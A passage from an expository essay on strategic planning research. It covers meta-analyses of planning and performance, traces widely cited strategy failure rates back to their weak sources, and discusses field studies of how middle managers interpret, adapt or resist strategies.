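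Planners usually replied that companies had planned badly, without enough support from top managers and against resistance lower down. Mintzberg answered that hardly any management technique had ever had more support from the top, and that planning caused much of the resistance because managers were told what to do without being asked what they wanted. George Steiner, a leading advocate of planning, made a stronger case. He agreed that a company run by intuitive geniuses would not need formal planning, but asked how many companies had such people and how often their intuition was right. Mintzberg's argument for immersion and insight depends on managers having both, and he does not count the managers who immersed themselves in the details and still chose badly.

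Some planners also gave up single forecasts. Before the first oil shock, planners at Royal Dutch Shell had asked managers to think through several possible futures, including one in which the price of oil rose steeply. Scenarios partly address the objection about prediction, since managers can prepare for a shock without knowing whether it will come. They also make the company's plan less informative to outsiders, who have to guess both which future will arrive and whether the company will respond as it said it would.

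Mintzberg's objections concern where strategies come from. An organization may still carry out a plan faithfully once it has one, especially if the plan only sets out the steps for a course already chosen, as at Air Canada.

### What the statistical studies found

From around 1970, researchers tried to find out whether planning improved performance by comparing how much firms planned with their profits or growth. Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, observed that after two decades some studies had found large benefits and others no benefit or slight harm, and that many had covered few firms. In a meta-analysis, he statistically combined earlier results from 29 samples, covering 2,496 organizations in total, and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. He also warned of extensive problems with how the studies had measured both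 planning and performance.

Small samples alone could have produced much of this disagreement, even without any real difference between the firms. Boyd's samples averaged 86 organizations. If the true correlation between planning and performance were 0.2 everywhere (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), a study of that size would find a statistically significant result only about 45% of the time, and about one study in thirty would find a negative correlation.

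Chet Miller and Laura Cardinal published another meta-analysis in 1994. Wolf and Floyd (2017), in *Strategic planning research*, say it found a positive but modest relationship between planning and financial performance. They regard 1994 as a turning point because most academic research on planning until then had been about this one relationship.

In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) included public bodies as well as companies. They found 919 journal articles on strategic planning and kept 31 studies with usable figures. These studies contained 87 correlations between planning and performance, which averaged 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271). When they used one average per study, so that no study counted more than once, the result was 0.255.

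A correlation of 0.229 means that differences in planning account for about 5% of the differences in performance. About 57 of every 100 organizations that plan more than the median would perform better than the median, compared with 43 of every 100 that plan less. The difference is real across thousands of organizations but too small to reliably predict how any one of them will perform.

George and his colleagues also found that results varied around the average far more than chance would produce. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread they estimated, roughly one setting in ten would have a negative correlation, and some others would have one above 0.5. They concluded that critics lacked support for their argument that planning makes organizations inflexible. The average is evidence against the claim that planning usually does harm, but planning could still harm a minority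 of organizations.

The correlation between planning and performance depended on how researchers measured performance and whom they asked. It was highest for effectiveness, meaning whether an organization achieved its goals, and lowest for efficiency. It was also lower in studies that took their information on planning and performance from different sources. For a private American firm with formal planning, the statistical model of George and colleagues gives a correlation of about 0.42 when the same people report on both planning and effectiveness, and about 0.25 when the sources are separate. With separate sources and financial performance as the measure, the correlation falls to about 0.11, which means that planning accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in financial performance between firms. This last figure is rough, because the gap between the results for effectiveness and financial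 performance could be due to chance.

Journals may prefer articles that find an effect, and George and his colleagues included only published studies. One of their two statistical tests for this bias found evidence of it and the other narrowly did not, so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.229.

The largest of these reviews, *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023), covers 183 independent samples, 84 of them new to meta-analysis. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), the researchers found a definite correlation between planning and performance, which was stable over time and stronger for manufacturing firms than for others.

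Hamann and colleagues also corrected for measurement error. Careless or ambiguous answers usually lower the observed correlation, so the correction raises it. If the questions on planning and on performance both have a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.29. The correction accounts only for random error. If managers overrate both their firm's planning and its results, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

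### Why the correlation does not show that plans were followed

In its announcement, TU Dresden tells doubtful managers that planning is still fruitful, and George and his colleagues write of its "impact". Both claims imply that planning improves performance, which a correlation can't establish, because firms in trouble may give up planning, as they may have done in Brews and Hunt's sample.

This effect can be large. Suppose 100 of 200 firms have planning departments, which make no difference to their results. In each group, half the firms do well and half do badly. Then 20 of the 50 struggling firms with planning departments close them, and a researcher surveys all 200 firms.

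| | Doing well | Doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Has planners | 50 | 30 |
| Has no planners | 50 | 70 |

The researcher finds that 63% of the firms with planners are doing well, compared with 42% of the others. The correlation is about 0.20, close to the average in the meta-analysis by George and his colleagues, even though planning had no effect on any firm. A researcher who had surveyed the same firms before and after the closures would have seen what happened, but many studies survey firms only once.

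Managers' own reports can also produce a correlation between planning and performance. An executive whose firm has just had a good year may remember its planning as thorough, for the same reasons that companies credit themselves with success in letters to shareholders. Another possibility is that competent managers plan carefully and also run their firms well in other ways. Planning may still help, since goals probably make it easier for people to coordinate their work, but we cannot tell from the studies how much of the correlation is due to that.

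Even proof that planning makes firms more profitable would not show whether they carried out their plans. Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell whom Mintzberg quotes, thought the real purpose of planning was to change how decision makers understand their business. Suppose the managers of a shipping company spend a month planning three new routes and discover while doing so that they have been losing money on an old one. If they close the old route and never open the new ones, the company will have become more profitable through planning without carrying out its plan for the new routes.

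The link with effectiveness seems more relevant, because an organization that achieves its goals has in one sense done what it said. But a hospital can meet its waiting-time target because a new clinic opens nearby, and a manager who expects to be judged on a target has reason to set a low one.

### Planning in the oil companies after the shocks

Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, examined the planning systems of eight large oil companies and found that they still planned, though differently than in the 1970s. This suggests that turbulence does not make planning impossible. Grant complained that both sides in the debate between design and emergence had been attacking caricatures, with little evidence of how companies really planned.

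The managers of the individual businesses had taken over much of the strategy-making. Headquarters gave them guidelines and demanding performance targets, and the annual cycle combined their separate plans. Grant called this "planned emergence". It resembles the umbrella strategy of Mintzberg and Waters, with a financial target as the main boundary. Grant thought the new systems made the companies more responsive but found little innovation in them.

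This change affects what an outsider can learn from a plan. Anyone can check whether a company built a refinery in a named port by the year it planned, but a plan to earn 12% on capital leaves the means open. The company might reach 12% by building the refinery, by selling it, or because the price of oil rises. Investors may find the target useful, but people who live near the refinery can learn almost nothing from it. Even if the company met most of its targets, that would not show that its actions had been predictable.

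Formal planning remains common. George and colleagues, citing publications from 2013 and 2017, write that it consistently ranks among the world's five most popular management approaches. The ranking does not show what share of large firms plan, and firms may use the same label for very different things, from a two-day meeting to a year-long cycle. Planning has also spread among public bodies, including Norwegian municipalities, American transit agencies and Canadian public services, and reforms in some countries have made it an expected part of government. A plan that an agency writes because the law requires it is weaker evidence of the agency's intentions than a plan that a company chooses to write is of the company's.

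## Surveys of failed execution and where the failure rates come from

The studies that link planning to profits don't show whether organizations carried out their plans. Some widely quoted figures put the share of strategies that fail in execution at between 50% and 90%. Dhar, Ellmer and Jameson (2026), in *We found the real reason 70% of transformations fail*, put the failure rate of corporate transformations at around 70% and write that it has not improved in decades. All three work at BCG, which companies hire to help with such transformations. Planview, which sells planning software, commissioned Economist Impact's *Bridging the gap* (2023), whose introduction repeats the claim that failure rates can reach 90%.

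Few of these failure rates come from a count of strategies, and the researchers who did count used very different definitions of failure. If the rates were accurate, almost any strategy a company announced would be more likely to fail than to succeed.

BCG has published different failure rates for organizational change. In *New Book Outlines Science-Based Principles for Making Organizational Change Stick*, a press release for a book by the same three consultants, Ellmer says that more than 70% of transformations fall short of their original goals. In an earlier article, BCG gave a failure rate of 50% for change programmes in general and 75% for the more complex and ambitious ones, and wrote that the rates had hardly changed in decades. The figures are compatible if every "transformation" is a complex programme, but a reader who sees only one figure can't know that.

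### Nine strategies out of ten

The usual source for the 90% failure rate is Walter Kiechel's article "Corporate Strategists Under Fire", published in *Fortune* in December 1982. Later writers cite Kiechel for the claim that fewer than 10% of companies, or of strategies, succeed in execution. In *Strategy implementation*, Cândido and Santos (2015) looked for the evidence behind this claim. They found that Kiechel had interviewed theorists, executives and consultants over several years but had not explained how he derived a percentage from their answers. They also searched the big consultancies' websites for a study the consultants might have been quoting, and wrote to the firms for a copy, but did not find one.

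The figure probably circulated widely among consultants. Peters (1982), in *The rational model has led us astray*, quotes a recent *Fortune* article that called it a "dirty little secret" of consultants and planners that 90% of all strategies "fail to get implemented". Kiechel's best-known article is dated 27 December 1982, too late for Peters to have plausibly quoted it, so *Fortune* had probably printed the claim earlier. Uttal (1983), in *The corporate culture vultures*, also in *Fortune*, attributed to leading consultants the narrower claim that at best one company in ten can carry out a complex new strategy.

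These two versions differ greatly. Suppose ten companies have ten strategies each, nine simple and one complex. Every company carries out its simple strategies, but only one carries out its complex one. Uttal's statement would then be exactly right, even though the companies had carried out 91 of their 100 strategies.

The claim that organizations realize only 10–30% of their intended strategy, often credited to Mintzberg, is no better supported. If the range is his, it is an experienced researcher's impression. Cândido and Santos found that his 1994 book on planning takes its failure rates from sources such as Kiechel, who had made no proper estimate. Mintzberg's own histories could not have produced the range either, because they started from actions and not from a full list of intentions.

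Other figures changed as writers passed them on. Cândido and Santos calculated from Daniel Gray's 1986 survey of 300 American executives and planners that 51% thought their planning system had failed because of difficulties in implementation (87% × 59%). Arnold Judson, a consultant at Gray's firm, used only the 87% and wrote of a failure rate of around 90%. In 1999 Ram Charan and Geoffrey Colvin estimated that bad execution caused 70% of the failures they had studied. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who invented a popular system for measuring company performance, turned this into the claim that 70% of strategies fail. If 30 of 100 strategies failed, 21 of them because of bad execution, then bad execution would account for 70% of the failures but would have caused only 21% of all the strategies to fail.

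### The 70% for change programmes

Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five publications that gave the 70% figure for change programmes and found no valid and reliable evidence to support it. In StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a former consultant who used to put the figure on his own slides retraces its origins.

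The failure rates go back to 1993, when Michael Hammer and James Champy were promoting "reengineering", the radical redesign of how a company does its work. They estimated that 50–70% of organizations that tried it did not achieve the dramatic results they intended, but they called the estimate unscientific. A company that hoped to halve its costs but cut them by a quarter would count as a failure. In 1995 Hammer complained that people had distorted the remark, and wrote that reengineering had no inherent success or failure rate.

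In 2000 Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School extended the claim to all change initiatives. They called the 70% failure rate a "brutal fact" and gave no source. Consultants at Bain wrote in 2008 that survey after survey still showed the same rate, but Hughes traced their references to a 2002 article that cited Beer and Nohria.

John Kotter, also of Harvard, estimated in 2008 that more than 70% of "needed change" never starts, never finishes, or finishes late, over budget and short of its aims. McKinsey cited him in a 2021 report. Nobody could check Kotter's number, because it includes changes that some people thought necessary but no one launched, and no organization keeps a list of those. Many of them were never intended strategies, since the organization's leaders may not have wanted them.

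The number also appeared in academic journals. In *Success and failure in organizational change*, published in the same journal and year as Hughes's 2011 article, Burnes and Jackson wrote that there was "substantial evidence" for it. Hughes (2022) reports in *Reflections* that the editors of a 2021 special issue of *Human Relations* cited his article for the claim that large-scale changes tend to fail. He asked for a correction, and the journal refused, partly on the grounds that any article is open to several interpretations.

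Hughes showed that no evidence supports the 70% failure rate, but this does not mean that most change programmes succeed. He doubts that a general rate exists, because whether a programme counts as a success can depend on the standard used, the place or the date.

### What Cândido and Santos found

Cândido and Santos made the most thorough attempt to collect the estimates. They searched a large database of academic journals, followed up the references, and looked through consultancies' websites and the national library catalogues of seven countries. They also sent more than 45 emails asking for studies they could not find.

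Consultancies produced 45% of the studies in the review, but the reviewers could not find some of the most quoted consultancy studies. One was a 1992 survey of British firms by the consultancy A.T. Kearney, the source of an 80% failure rate for total quality management (TQM), a company-wide effort to reduce defects. Kearney no longer had a copy, but researchers had kept citing the survey, often from newspapers or each other's work.

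Cândido and Santos give a range of failure rates from 28% to 90% for strategies in general, but their own table includes lower figures from a 1998 survey of British managers. In that survey, 8% agreed that recent changes had been widely damaging, and 22% disagreed that they had been broadly beneficial. For particular kinds of strategy, such as mergers or new production technology, the estimates range from 7% to 91%.

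Differences between kinds of strategy explain only part of this spread, because estimates for a single kind vary almost as much. Estimated failure rates for TQM alone are 7%, 14%, 41%, 53% and Kearney's 80%. The 7% comes from a small survey of senior managers in Ireland, who judged the overall success of their firms' programmes. The 41% comes from researchers who followed 109 firms in Northern Ireland for five years and also counted programmes that firms had dropped. The 41% figure deserves more weight, since a firm that has dropped its programme may not appear in a survey of firms that have one.

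The studies also differ in whether they cover a single project, such as one new product, or the strategy of a whole business, and in whether they use financial results or managers' opinions. Several of the failure rates were only remarks in an introduction. Cândido and Santos conclude that the true rate remains undetermined, and that most published estimates rest on evidence that is "outdated, fragmentary, fragile or just absent".

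Their conclusion is sound, but two of their further suggestions are weaker. They think failure rates have probably fallen since the 1980s as managers learned how to implement strategy. The pre-2000 studies in their table used a mixture of interviews, case studies and questionnaires, while almost all the later ones surveyed managers, so the change of method could explain part of the decline. The decline is also not steady, with a failure rate of 30% from 1987 and one of 67% from 2008. Their graph also includes Charan and Colvin's 70%, even though they point out that it is not a failure rate.

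They also suspect that consultancies exaggerate failure to sell their services. Consultancies clearly have that motive, and most of the highest figures do come from them. But the 28% at the bottom of their range also comes from a consultancy. McKinsey got it in 2006 by asking executives how effective their strategic planning was. Two years later, McKinsey asked executives about the success of organizational transformations and got a failure rate of 67%. The rate probably rose more because the question changed than because of any change in motive.

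Cândido and Santos's definition of failure is a larger difficulty for anyone interested in the gap between plans and actions. They counted a strategy as failed if the organization either did not implement it or implemented it with poor results. None of the rates in their range can therefore be used as a realization rate without examining the study it came from.

### One hundred initiatives and three failure rates

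Suppose a group of companies announces 100 initiatives, and five years later a researcher finds out what became of each.

| What happened | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Never started | 20 |
| Started but not finished | 30 |
| Finished but short of target | 30 |
| Finished and on target | 20 |

The failure rate for the same companies depends on how failure is defined. It is 20% if failure means that the company never started the initiative, 50% if it means that the company did not finish it, and 80% if it means that the initiative missed its target for any reason.

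The failure rate also depends on which initiatives are in the sample. Executives who answer a question about "transformations at your company" will probably leave out those that never started. If 80 initiatives start and 60 miss their target, the failure rate is 75%. If 30 of those 60 were abandoned, a researcher who looks only at finished initiatives will find 30 failures among 50, a rate of 60%.

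An outsider has to choose the definition of failure that fits their decision. A firm that supplies equipment at the start of a project can expect an order from 80 of these initiatives. A town that has been promised a working factory should expect 50 of them to deliver. The 80% failure rate matters to shareholders, but a supplier who relied on it would expect far too few orders.

In real studies too, the failure rate depends on how success is defined. Christopher Voss followed 14 companies that were installing advanced manufacturing technology. According to Cândido and Santos, the technology worked in all 14, raised productivity in 12 and brought other benefits, such as better quality, in 8. Only 2 companies became more competitive. The failure rate could therefore be 0%, 14%, 43% or 86%. Cândido and Santos list it in their table as 86%, although every company had done what it set out to do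 with the technology.

IBM's 2008 survey of 1,532 people who managed change projects reported that 59% of projects failed to meet their objectives in full. That figure includes 44% that missed at least one of their goals for time, budget and quality, and 15% that either missed every goal or were stopped by management. At most 15% of the projects were therefore abandoned, so someone who only wanted to predict whether a company would complete a project it had started could be fairly confident that it would. The survey again leaves out projects that never started.

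### Nutt's decisions

Paul Nutt, a management professor at Ohio State University, came closer than most to measuring whether organizations do what they decide to do. In a 1987 study, he examined 68 strategic planning projects, mainly in hospitals and other non-profit organizations in the United States and Canada. He interviewed executives, read the organizations' documents and wrote an account of each project. He dropped any case in which he could not reconcile the executives' memories, the documents and his account. According to Cândido and Santos, organizations had abandoned, rejected or shelved 30% of the projects.

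This measures action, not profits, so a realization rate of about 70% is a reasonable starting point. The figure is not strictly a realization rate, because it counts plans that top managers rejected, and those were never the organization's intention. Nutt also warned that organizations willing to take part were likely to offer him work they were proud of, which would make the failure rate too low.

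He later used similar methods on 356 decisions by senior managers in companies, public bodies and non-profit organizations. This time he looked at how long each decision stayed in force and how much of it was still in use after two years. The title of his 1999 paper on the results states that half the decisions in organizations fail.

Both rates can be correct because they use different standards. An organization that adopts a new purchasing system and drops it after eighteen months has carried out its decision by the first standard but failed by the second. The second standard is more useful to a supplier who needs the system to last, but it counts every abandoned decision as a failure, even when managers have learned that the decision was bad and dropped it, as Mintzberg and Quinn would want them to do.

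Nutt's evidence is better than the consultants' impressions because he compared several people's accounts with documents. His sample was not random, though, and his procedure may have excluded the most disputed decisions, because people's accounts of those are least likely to agree. His figures suggest that organizations put most of their formal decisions into practice and keep about half of them in use. The figures don't apply to plans that have only been announced, because an organization can announce a plan long before its managers have made the decisions needed to carry it out.

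### The 63% of promised performance

Michael Mankins and Richard Steele, of the consultancy Marakon Associates, published another much-quoted figure in 2005. From a survey of senior executives at 197 companies with sales above $500 million, they reported that companies on average deliver only 63% of the financial performance they promise in their strategies. Writers who mention the 37% shortfall often call it a failure of execution.

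The 63% is the share of forecast financial results, such as profits, that companies achieved. It is not the share of planned actions they carried out or of strategies that succeeded. A company that promised an extra $100 million in profit and earned $63 million may have done everything in its plan. Its planners may have promised too much, perhaps because a modest forecast would not have won investment.

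Cândido and Santos list the same survey with a failure rate of 33%. They chose their own threshold, counting a company as a failure if it achieved less than half of its plan's potential. The two figures can both be correct. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, if 33 deliver 30% of what they promised and the other 67 deliver 79%, the average is 63% and the failure rate is 33%. All 100 have missed their forecasts, however, so a consultant who counted any shortfall as failure could report a rate of 100%.

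### Executives as judges

Nearly all the recent figures come from executives' opinions of their own companies. StrategyU lists surveys from 2008 to 2024 with success rates between 12% and 88%. The 12% comes from Bain, which counted a programme as a success only if it achieved its full original ambition. The 88% comes from Prosci, which sells training in change management, and covers only projects with excellent change management.

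Executives may judge change too generously. Dhar and colleagues report that around 70% of executives in their research felt positive about a change they knew nothing about, while employees are more often anxious or frustrated. Employees can also misjudge results. In a study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals, quoted by StrategyU, staff sometimes believed that costs and quality had got worse when both had improved. In the 1998 survey of British managers, 67% said that too many initiatives were running at once for anyone to evaluate a change properly.

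The advice that usually follows the failure rate is based on the same opinions. McKinsey found in 2021 that 78% of companies that took all 24 of its recommended actions reported success, compared with 31% overall. The actions may help, but the figures can't show how much they help because the same people reported both the actions and the outcome, as in many of the studies of planning and performance.

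Some surveys that writers quote alongside these figures measure whether managers know their firm's priorities, not whether the firm acts on them.

### How to make a better estimate

Cândido and Santos propose five principles for researchers who want to estimate a failure rate:

1. Describe the organizations and their circumstances, including size, industry, ownership and the state of the economy.
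2. Specify the kind of strategy, and whether it is new or a change to an existing one.
3. Define failure beforehand by naming the intended outcomes, how to measure them and the level that counts as success.
4. Explain how the data were collected and analysed, with evidence that the measurements are reliable.
5. State the weaknesses that limit how far the result applies elsewhere.

The third principle would help most. Under it, Kiechel's consultants would have had to say whether nine in ten companies never started their strategies or were merely disappointed by the results. But a researcher could follow all five principles and still confuse action with results, for instance by defining success as a 10% rise in profits.

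To estimate a realization rate, researchers need a dated list of intentions. For each intention, including those never acted on, they must record separately whether the organization started it, finished it and met its target. Surveys of executives rarely allow this, because executives report on the initiatives they happen to remember. Public announcements do allow it, because researchers can collect them on the day they appear and check each one against later records.

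## Fieldwork on middle managers: how a strategy changes on its way down

Top managers rarely carry out a strategy themselves. They hand it to middle managers, who have to turn it into work. A failure rate doesn't show where in an organization the action departed from the plan, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed middle managers and persuaded some to keep diaries.

Suppose the board of a bank decides to win more small-business customers. The chief executive tells the regional managers, who tell the branch managers. A year later, four branches are not doing what the board had in mind. One manager forgot the presentation and carried on as before. Another thought the board wanted more loans, as it had in the last campaign, but this time it wanted more current accounts. A third works in a farming district with hardly any shops, so she tried to win farmers instead. The fourth earns his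 bonus on mortgages, so he lets small-business applications wait.

Head office sees four branches off plan, but each is off plan for a different reason. One manager did not hear the instruction, one misunderstood it, one adapted it to local facts and one resisted it. An outsider could have predicted the farmers from a map and the delays from the bonus scheme, but could not have predicted either from the board's announcement.

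### Managers who cannot name the priorities

Donald Sull of the MIT Sloan School of Management and his colleagues tested whether managers knew their company's strategy by asking them to list its main priorities. Only 55% of middle managers could name even one of the top five (Sull, Homkes and Sull, 2015, *Why strategy execution unravels*). The chief executive of a London professional services firm had recited the priorities at the start of every monthly management meeting, and 84% of her staff said in another survey that they were clear about them, but fewer than a third of her management team could name two.

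Fortune's *Your Boss Probably Has No Clue What Your Company's Top Priorities Are* (2015) describes the same research at a larger scale, with more than 11,000 senior managers in over 400 companies. About a third could name their company's top three goals. *No One Knows Your Strategy*, a later analysis of 124 organizations in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 28% of executives and middle managers could list three priorities. The scoring was lenient, since each person had five tries and any three matches with the official list were enough, even if the company had five priorities.

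Most of the loss occurred near the top. In the typical company, 51% of the top team could list the priorities, compared with 22% of the executives who reported to them, and the decline below that was more gradual. At one technology company, two of the eleven members of the top team named no official priority, and the team named eight others that were not on the list. Yet 97% of the company's senior leaders had said they clearly understood its priorities. *Senior managers sensemaking and responses to strategic change* helps to explain such differences. It found that senior teams receive change from the centre as well as leading it, and interpret it according to their local circumstances.

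Managers can act on a priority that they cannot name. A branch manager with a monthly target for small-business accounts may work towards it every day without knowing that small business is one of the bank's five priorities, while a colleague may recite all five and ignore them. Sull's team did not measure whether executives were committed to the priorities they named, so the 28% is not an upper limit on how much of a strategy a company will carry out. The 97% is still a useful warning, because a chief executive who tells investors that the whole company understands the strategy may be relying on a similar survey.

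### The diaries at Utilco

Managers who hear an instruction may still understand it differently from the people who gave it. Balogun (2006), in *Managing Change*, studied this at "Utilco", a privatized British utility that reorganized in the mid-1990s under pressure from new regulation. Consultants and senior managers split the business of more than 3,500 people into three divisions. A core division of about 300 would develop the business and deal with customers, while Engineering and Services would work for it under contract. The contracts were supposed to show what each service cost, and the company could eventually give the work to outside firms if its own divisions did it badly.

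Twenty-six middle managers from the three divisions kept diaries for about a year. Every fortnight they wrote down what was going well or badly and why, what problems they expected, which events had mattered and what rumours they had heard. Balogun also interviewed them at the start and end and collected company documents. Unlike the Honda executives, they wrote about the past two weeks without knowing how things would turn out.

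Many of the managers had been through earlier restructurings that changed little, and they assumed this one would be the same. They also expected the planners to give them detailed job descriptions, as the company always had. The descriptions never came, so the managers had to negotiate with one another over who did what.

The planners had told staff to continue with "business as usual" until the department responsible for each task in the new structure was ready to take it over. Some managers came to see the phrase as an excuse, because the core division was slow to take on its new duties. Meanwhile the job cuts went ahead on schedule, which left Engineering and Services with too few people for the work they still had.

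The contracts caused more trouble, because engineers who had thought of the network as theirs now heard that the core division owned it and they were merely contractors. Staff became reluctant to do anything that would not be in their contract, and Engineering denied core staff access to a database of works. The three directors met in October and issued a plan to improve relations, but staff saw no action to address the hostility. A cartoon went round showing the divisions at war in trenches behind barbed wire.

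Some of the unplanned results helped the company. The core division's director abolished reserved parking for senior managers and parked away from the offices himself, although he arrived at 6.30 in the morning. His staff told one another stories about this and began to believe that the old culture of blame was fading, before the company's official culture-change programme had started. Some core managers also decided on their own to repair relations with Engineering. By the second year the divisions were cooperating through the contracts, though uneasily.

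Utilco created the divisions, cut the jobs and introduced the contracts, so a researcher with a checklist might have given it a high realization rate. But staff spent much of the first year defending their own divisions, which nobody had planned. For this reason, Balogun criticizes managers who monitor change by ticking off activities, and recommends that they continually check how people are interpreting what happens.

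Balogun argues that managers made sense of the change mainly by talking to their peers, and that official messages from above mattered less. The diaries support this, though they included a question about rumours and so would naturally contain many. Her presence also affected events, and a similar company without a researcher might have had a worse year. In return for access, she sent the directors regular reports based on the diaries, and the core director responded by setting up a team to answer questions about the office move and producing a directory of responsibilities. One manager said such concerns would never have reached a director before.

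Differences in understanding need not last. Balogun and Johnson (2004), in *Organizational restructuring and middle manager sensemaking*, traced how middle managers' views developed during an imposed move from a hierarchical to a decentralized organization. The managers started with a shared understanding, then split into clusters, and finally reached an understanding that was "shared but differentiated". In *From Intended Strategies to Unintended Outcomes* (2005), Balogun and Johnson concluded that informal talk among managers contributes to intended as well as unintended outcomes, as when gossip at Utilco spread both the hostility and the news about the parking spaces.

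### Adaptation and resistance

Managers can also understand an instruction and still decide to do something else. Christie and Tippmann (2024), in *Intended or unintended strategy?*, interviewed 40 middle managers at large companies about 122 strategies that their superiors had told them to implement. Only 30, or 24.6%, went ahead substantially as intended and roughly on time. The managers significantly delayed, substantially changed or never implemented the other 92.

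This cannot be treated as a realization rate for companies in general. Christie recruited the managers through her own professional network, and the interviewers specifically asked what they had changed. The managers also chose which strategies to discuss and may have favored departures, which make better stories than plans that went smoothly. Delay counts as a departure too, so a strategy implemented in full but very late is grouped with one that a manager quietly dropped.

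Managers worked with their superiors on 87% of the strategies they implemented as intended, but on only 27% of those that departed from the plan. If that pattern is common, executives at head office often don't know that a middle manager has changed the plan, and they will sincerely repeat in public a strategy that parts of the company have abandoned. Some of the other differences between the two groups are nearly circular. Managers used "flexibility" in 88% of the departures and 3% of the strategies implemented as intended, but the term meant making changes to a strategy, so a large gap was almost inevitable.

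Christie and Tippmann did not judge whether the departures from strategy were good for the companies, and their categories don't separate adaptation from resistance. One manager told them that her financial targets were fixed but that she could adapt how she reached them. She also gave some tasks low priority in favour of work that engaged her and suited her knowledge. Another said that someone who was not committed to a strategy would do enough to be seen carrying it out. Even the manager may not know whether a decision came more from judgement or convenience.

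Guth and Macmillan (1986), in *Strategy implementation versus middle management self‐interest*, started from expectancy theory, which holds that people put effort into a task when they expect to succeed and value what success will bring. The fourth branch manager at the hypothetical bank could easily win small-business accounts, but each hour he spends on them costs him mortgage commission, so the theory predicts that he will make little effort. He might work to make the new strategy fail if it threatened to close his mortgage desk, which Guth and Macmillan called "counter effort".

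Guth and MacMillan concluded that middle managers who believe a strategy harms their interests can redirect it, delay it, carry it out badly or sabotage it completely. They described their evidence as strong "if indirect". It supports the claim that managers can do these things, but it does not show how often they do. Head office is also likely to see resistance where there is none. Balogun points out that an overloaded manager can block a change by having no time for it, and the job cuts at Utilco had created that problem.

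An outsider can sometimes foresee resistance by asking who would lose from a strategy and whether top managers could carry it out without those people. A bank that announces a move away from mortgages but still pays bonuses on them gives its branches a reason to ignore the announcement. Incentives can also change a strategy without anyone deliberately obstructing it, as when Intel's planners moved the company out of memory chips by following its own rule on margins.

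### When departing from the plan helps

Steven Floyd and Bill Wooldridge, two American management scholars, argued in the 1990s that carrying out orders is only one of four strategic roles that middle managers play.

| | In line with the current strategy | Departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Towards superiors | Synthesizing information | Championing alternatives |
| Towards subordinates | Implementing deliberate strategy | Facilitating adaptability |

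The branch manager in the farming district plays all four roles if she reports what local customers want, proposes that the bank open a farm-lending unit, gets her staff to sell the accounts head office asked for, and lets one employee try out a loan that farmers repay after the harvest. If the board adopts her proposal, farm lending, which was outside the bank's old strategy, becomes part of the new one.

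Wooldridge and Floyd found in 1990 that companies did better when middle managers generated strategic options, but they measured performance by people's opinions. Ahearne, Lam and Kraus used company records instead in *Performance Impact of Middle Managers’ Adaptive Strategy Implementation* (2014). They surveyed 43 sales directors and 285 district sales managers at a large American company that sells cleaning and sanitizing products. The sales managers rated how much they championed alternatives and helped their salespeople adapt. The researchers compared these ratings with each district's sales relative to quota, growth and share of new customers.

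Performance rose as managers adapted the strategy more, up to a point, and then fell. Ahearne and his colleagues explain the curve as a balance between flexibility and control. A manager who never adapts uses the same approach on a hospital and a hotel, while one who adapts everything leaves the salespeople without a common direction. Directors who receive too many proposals also find it hard to choose any. Championing ideas upward improved performance more for managers whom many colleagues consulted. Helping salespeople adapt improved it more for managers with many contacts outside their own region, who could learn from other people's failures.

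In the same study, managers who championed alternatives more also reported implementing the official strategy more (a correlation of 0.41), which suggests that obedience and adaptation can go together. The two roles had almost the same correlation with district performance, 0.39 and 0.41. As in the studies of planning and performance, though, good managers may do more of everything, or managers may rate themselves more highly when results are good. The study also covers only one company, whose sales managers already had some freedom over how to sell, so the benefits of adaptation may not extend to workplaces with less freedom, such as nuclear plants.

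### If each layer keeps 90%

Small changes at each level of management can add up. As a rough model, suppose an instruction passes through five layers of managers and each preserves 90% of what reaches it. The staff at the bottom would receive only about 59% (0.9⁵) of what the chief executive said, even though no manager in the chain had done badly.

The answer changes a good deal under other assumptions.

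| Assumption | Share that arrives |
|---|---|
| Each layer loses a different tenth of the original | 50% |
| Each layer loses a tenth of what reaches it | 59% |
| As above, but managers check with their boss and recover half of each loss | 77% |
| No checking, but the chief executive also addresses staff directly, and they pick up half of what is missing | 80% |
| All five layers lose the same tenth | 90% |

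Managers with the same training and experience tend to misread the same things, so their errors are not independent, and less of the instruction is lost than the basic model predicts. Their shared misunderstanding is harder to notice, however, because nobody at any level has a different version to compare it with. Errors made higher up also affect more branches. If a regional manager misreads the instruction, every branch in the region gets it wrong, while a branch manager's mistake affects only that branch.

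Correction seems to matter in practice. In *Strategic change and sensemaking practice*, 42 middle managers in three organizations kept weekly diaries for 12 weeks. Frequent, formal discussion with leaders helped them most in understanding a strategic change, as long as the leaders kept taking part after the launch. The researchers analysed 355 of a possible 504 diaries, and the managers who skipped weeks may have been those with the least time for discussion.

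Sull's surveys similarly found that, of 69 items, the best predictor of whether managers knew the priorities was whether their bosses consistently explained why the team's goals mattered to both the team and the company. Only half of the executives just below the top team said their boss did this. Balogun likewise advises leaders to make sure people understand the principles of a change more than its details. Armies give officers a short statement of their commander's purpose for the same reason.

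The surveys also contradict the assumption of equal losses. Executives just below the top team were only 43% as likely as the team itself to know the priorities (22% against 51%). At that rate, about 4% of managers two levels further down would know them, but the actual decline was much smaller. The model also assumes a complete instruction at the top, which about half of the top team could not have supplied. Finally, it treats every change as a loss, but Utilco's managers had to work out most of their new jobs themselves, so much of what reached the bottom had never been in the plan.

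### Implementation as continuing adjustment

Implementation researchers increasingly think that managers revise a strategy as they carry it out. Weiser, Jarzabkowski and Laamanen (2020), in *Completing the adaptive turn*, reviewed 185 articles and found that early researchers mostly studied how to design an implementation plan with the right structures, incentives and controls, and less often studied how people carried it out. From the early 2000s, studies of how people interpret and adapt strategies overtook that work. To combine the two approaches, Weiser and her colleagues define implementation as a continuous interplay of working out and reconsidering the strategy, putting it into action, and coordinating the people involved.

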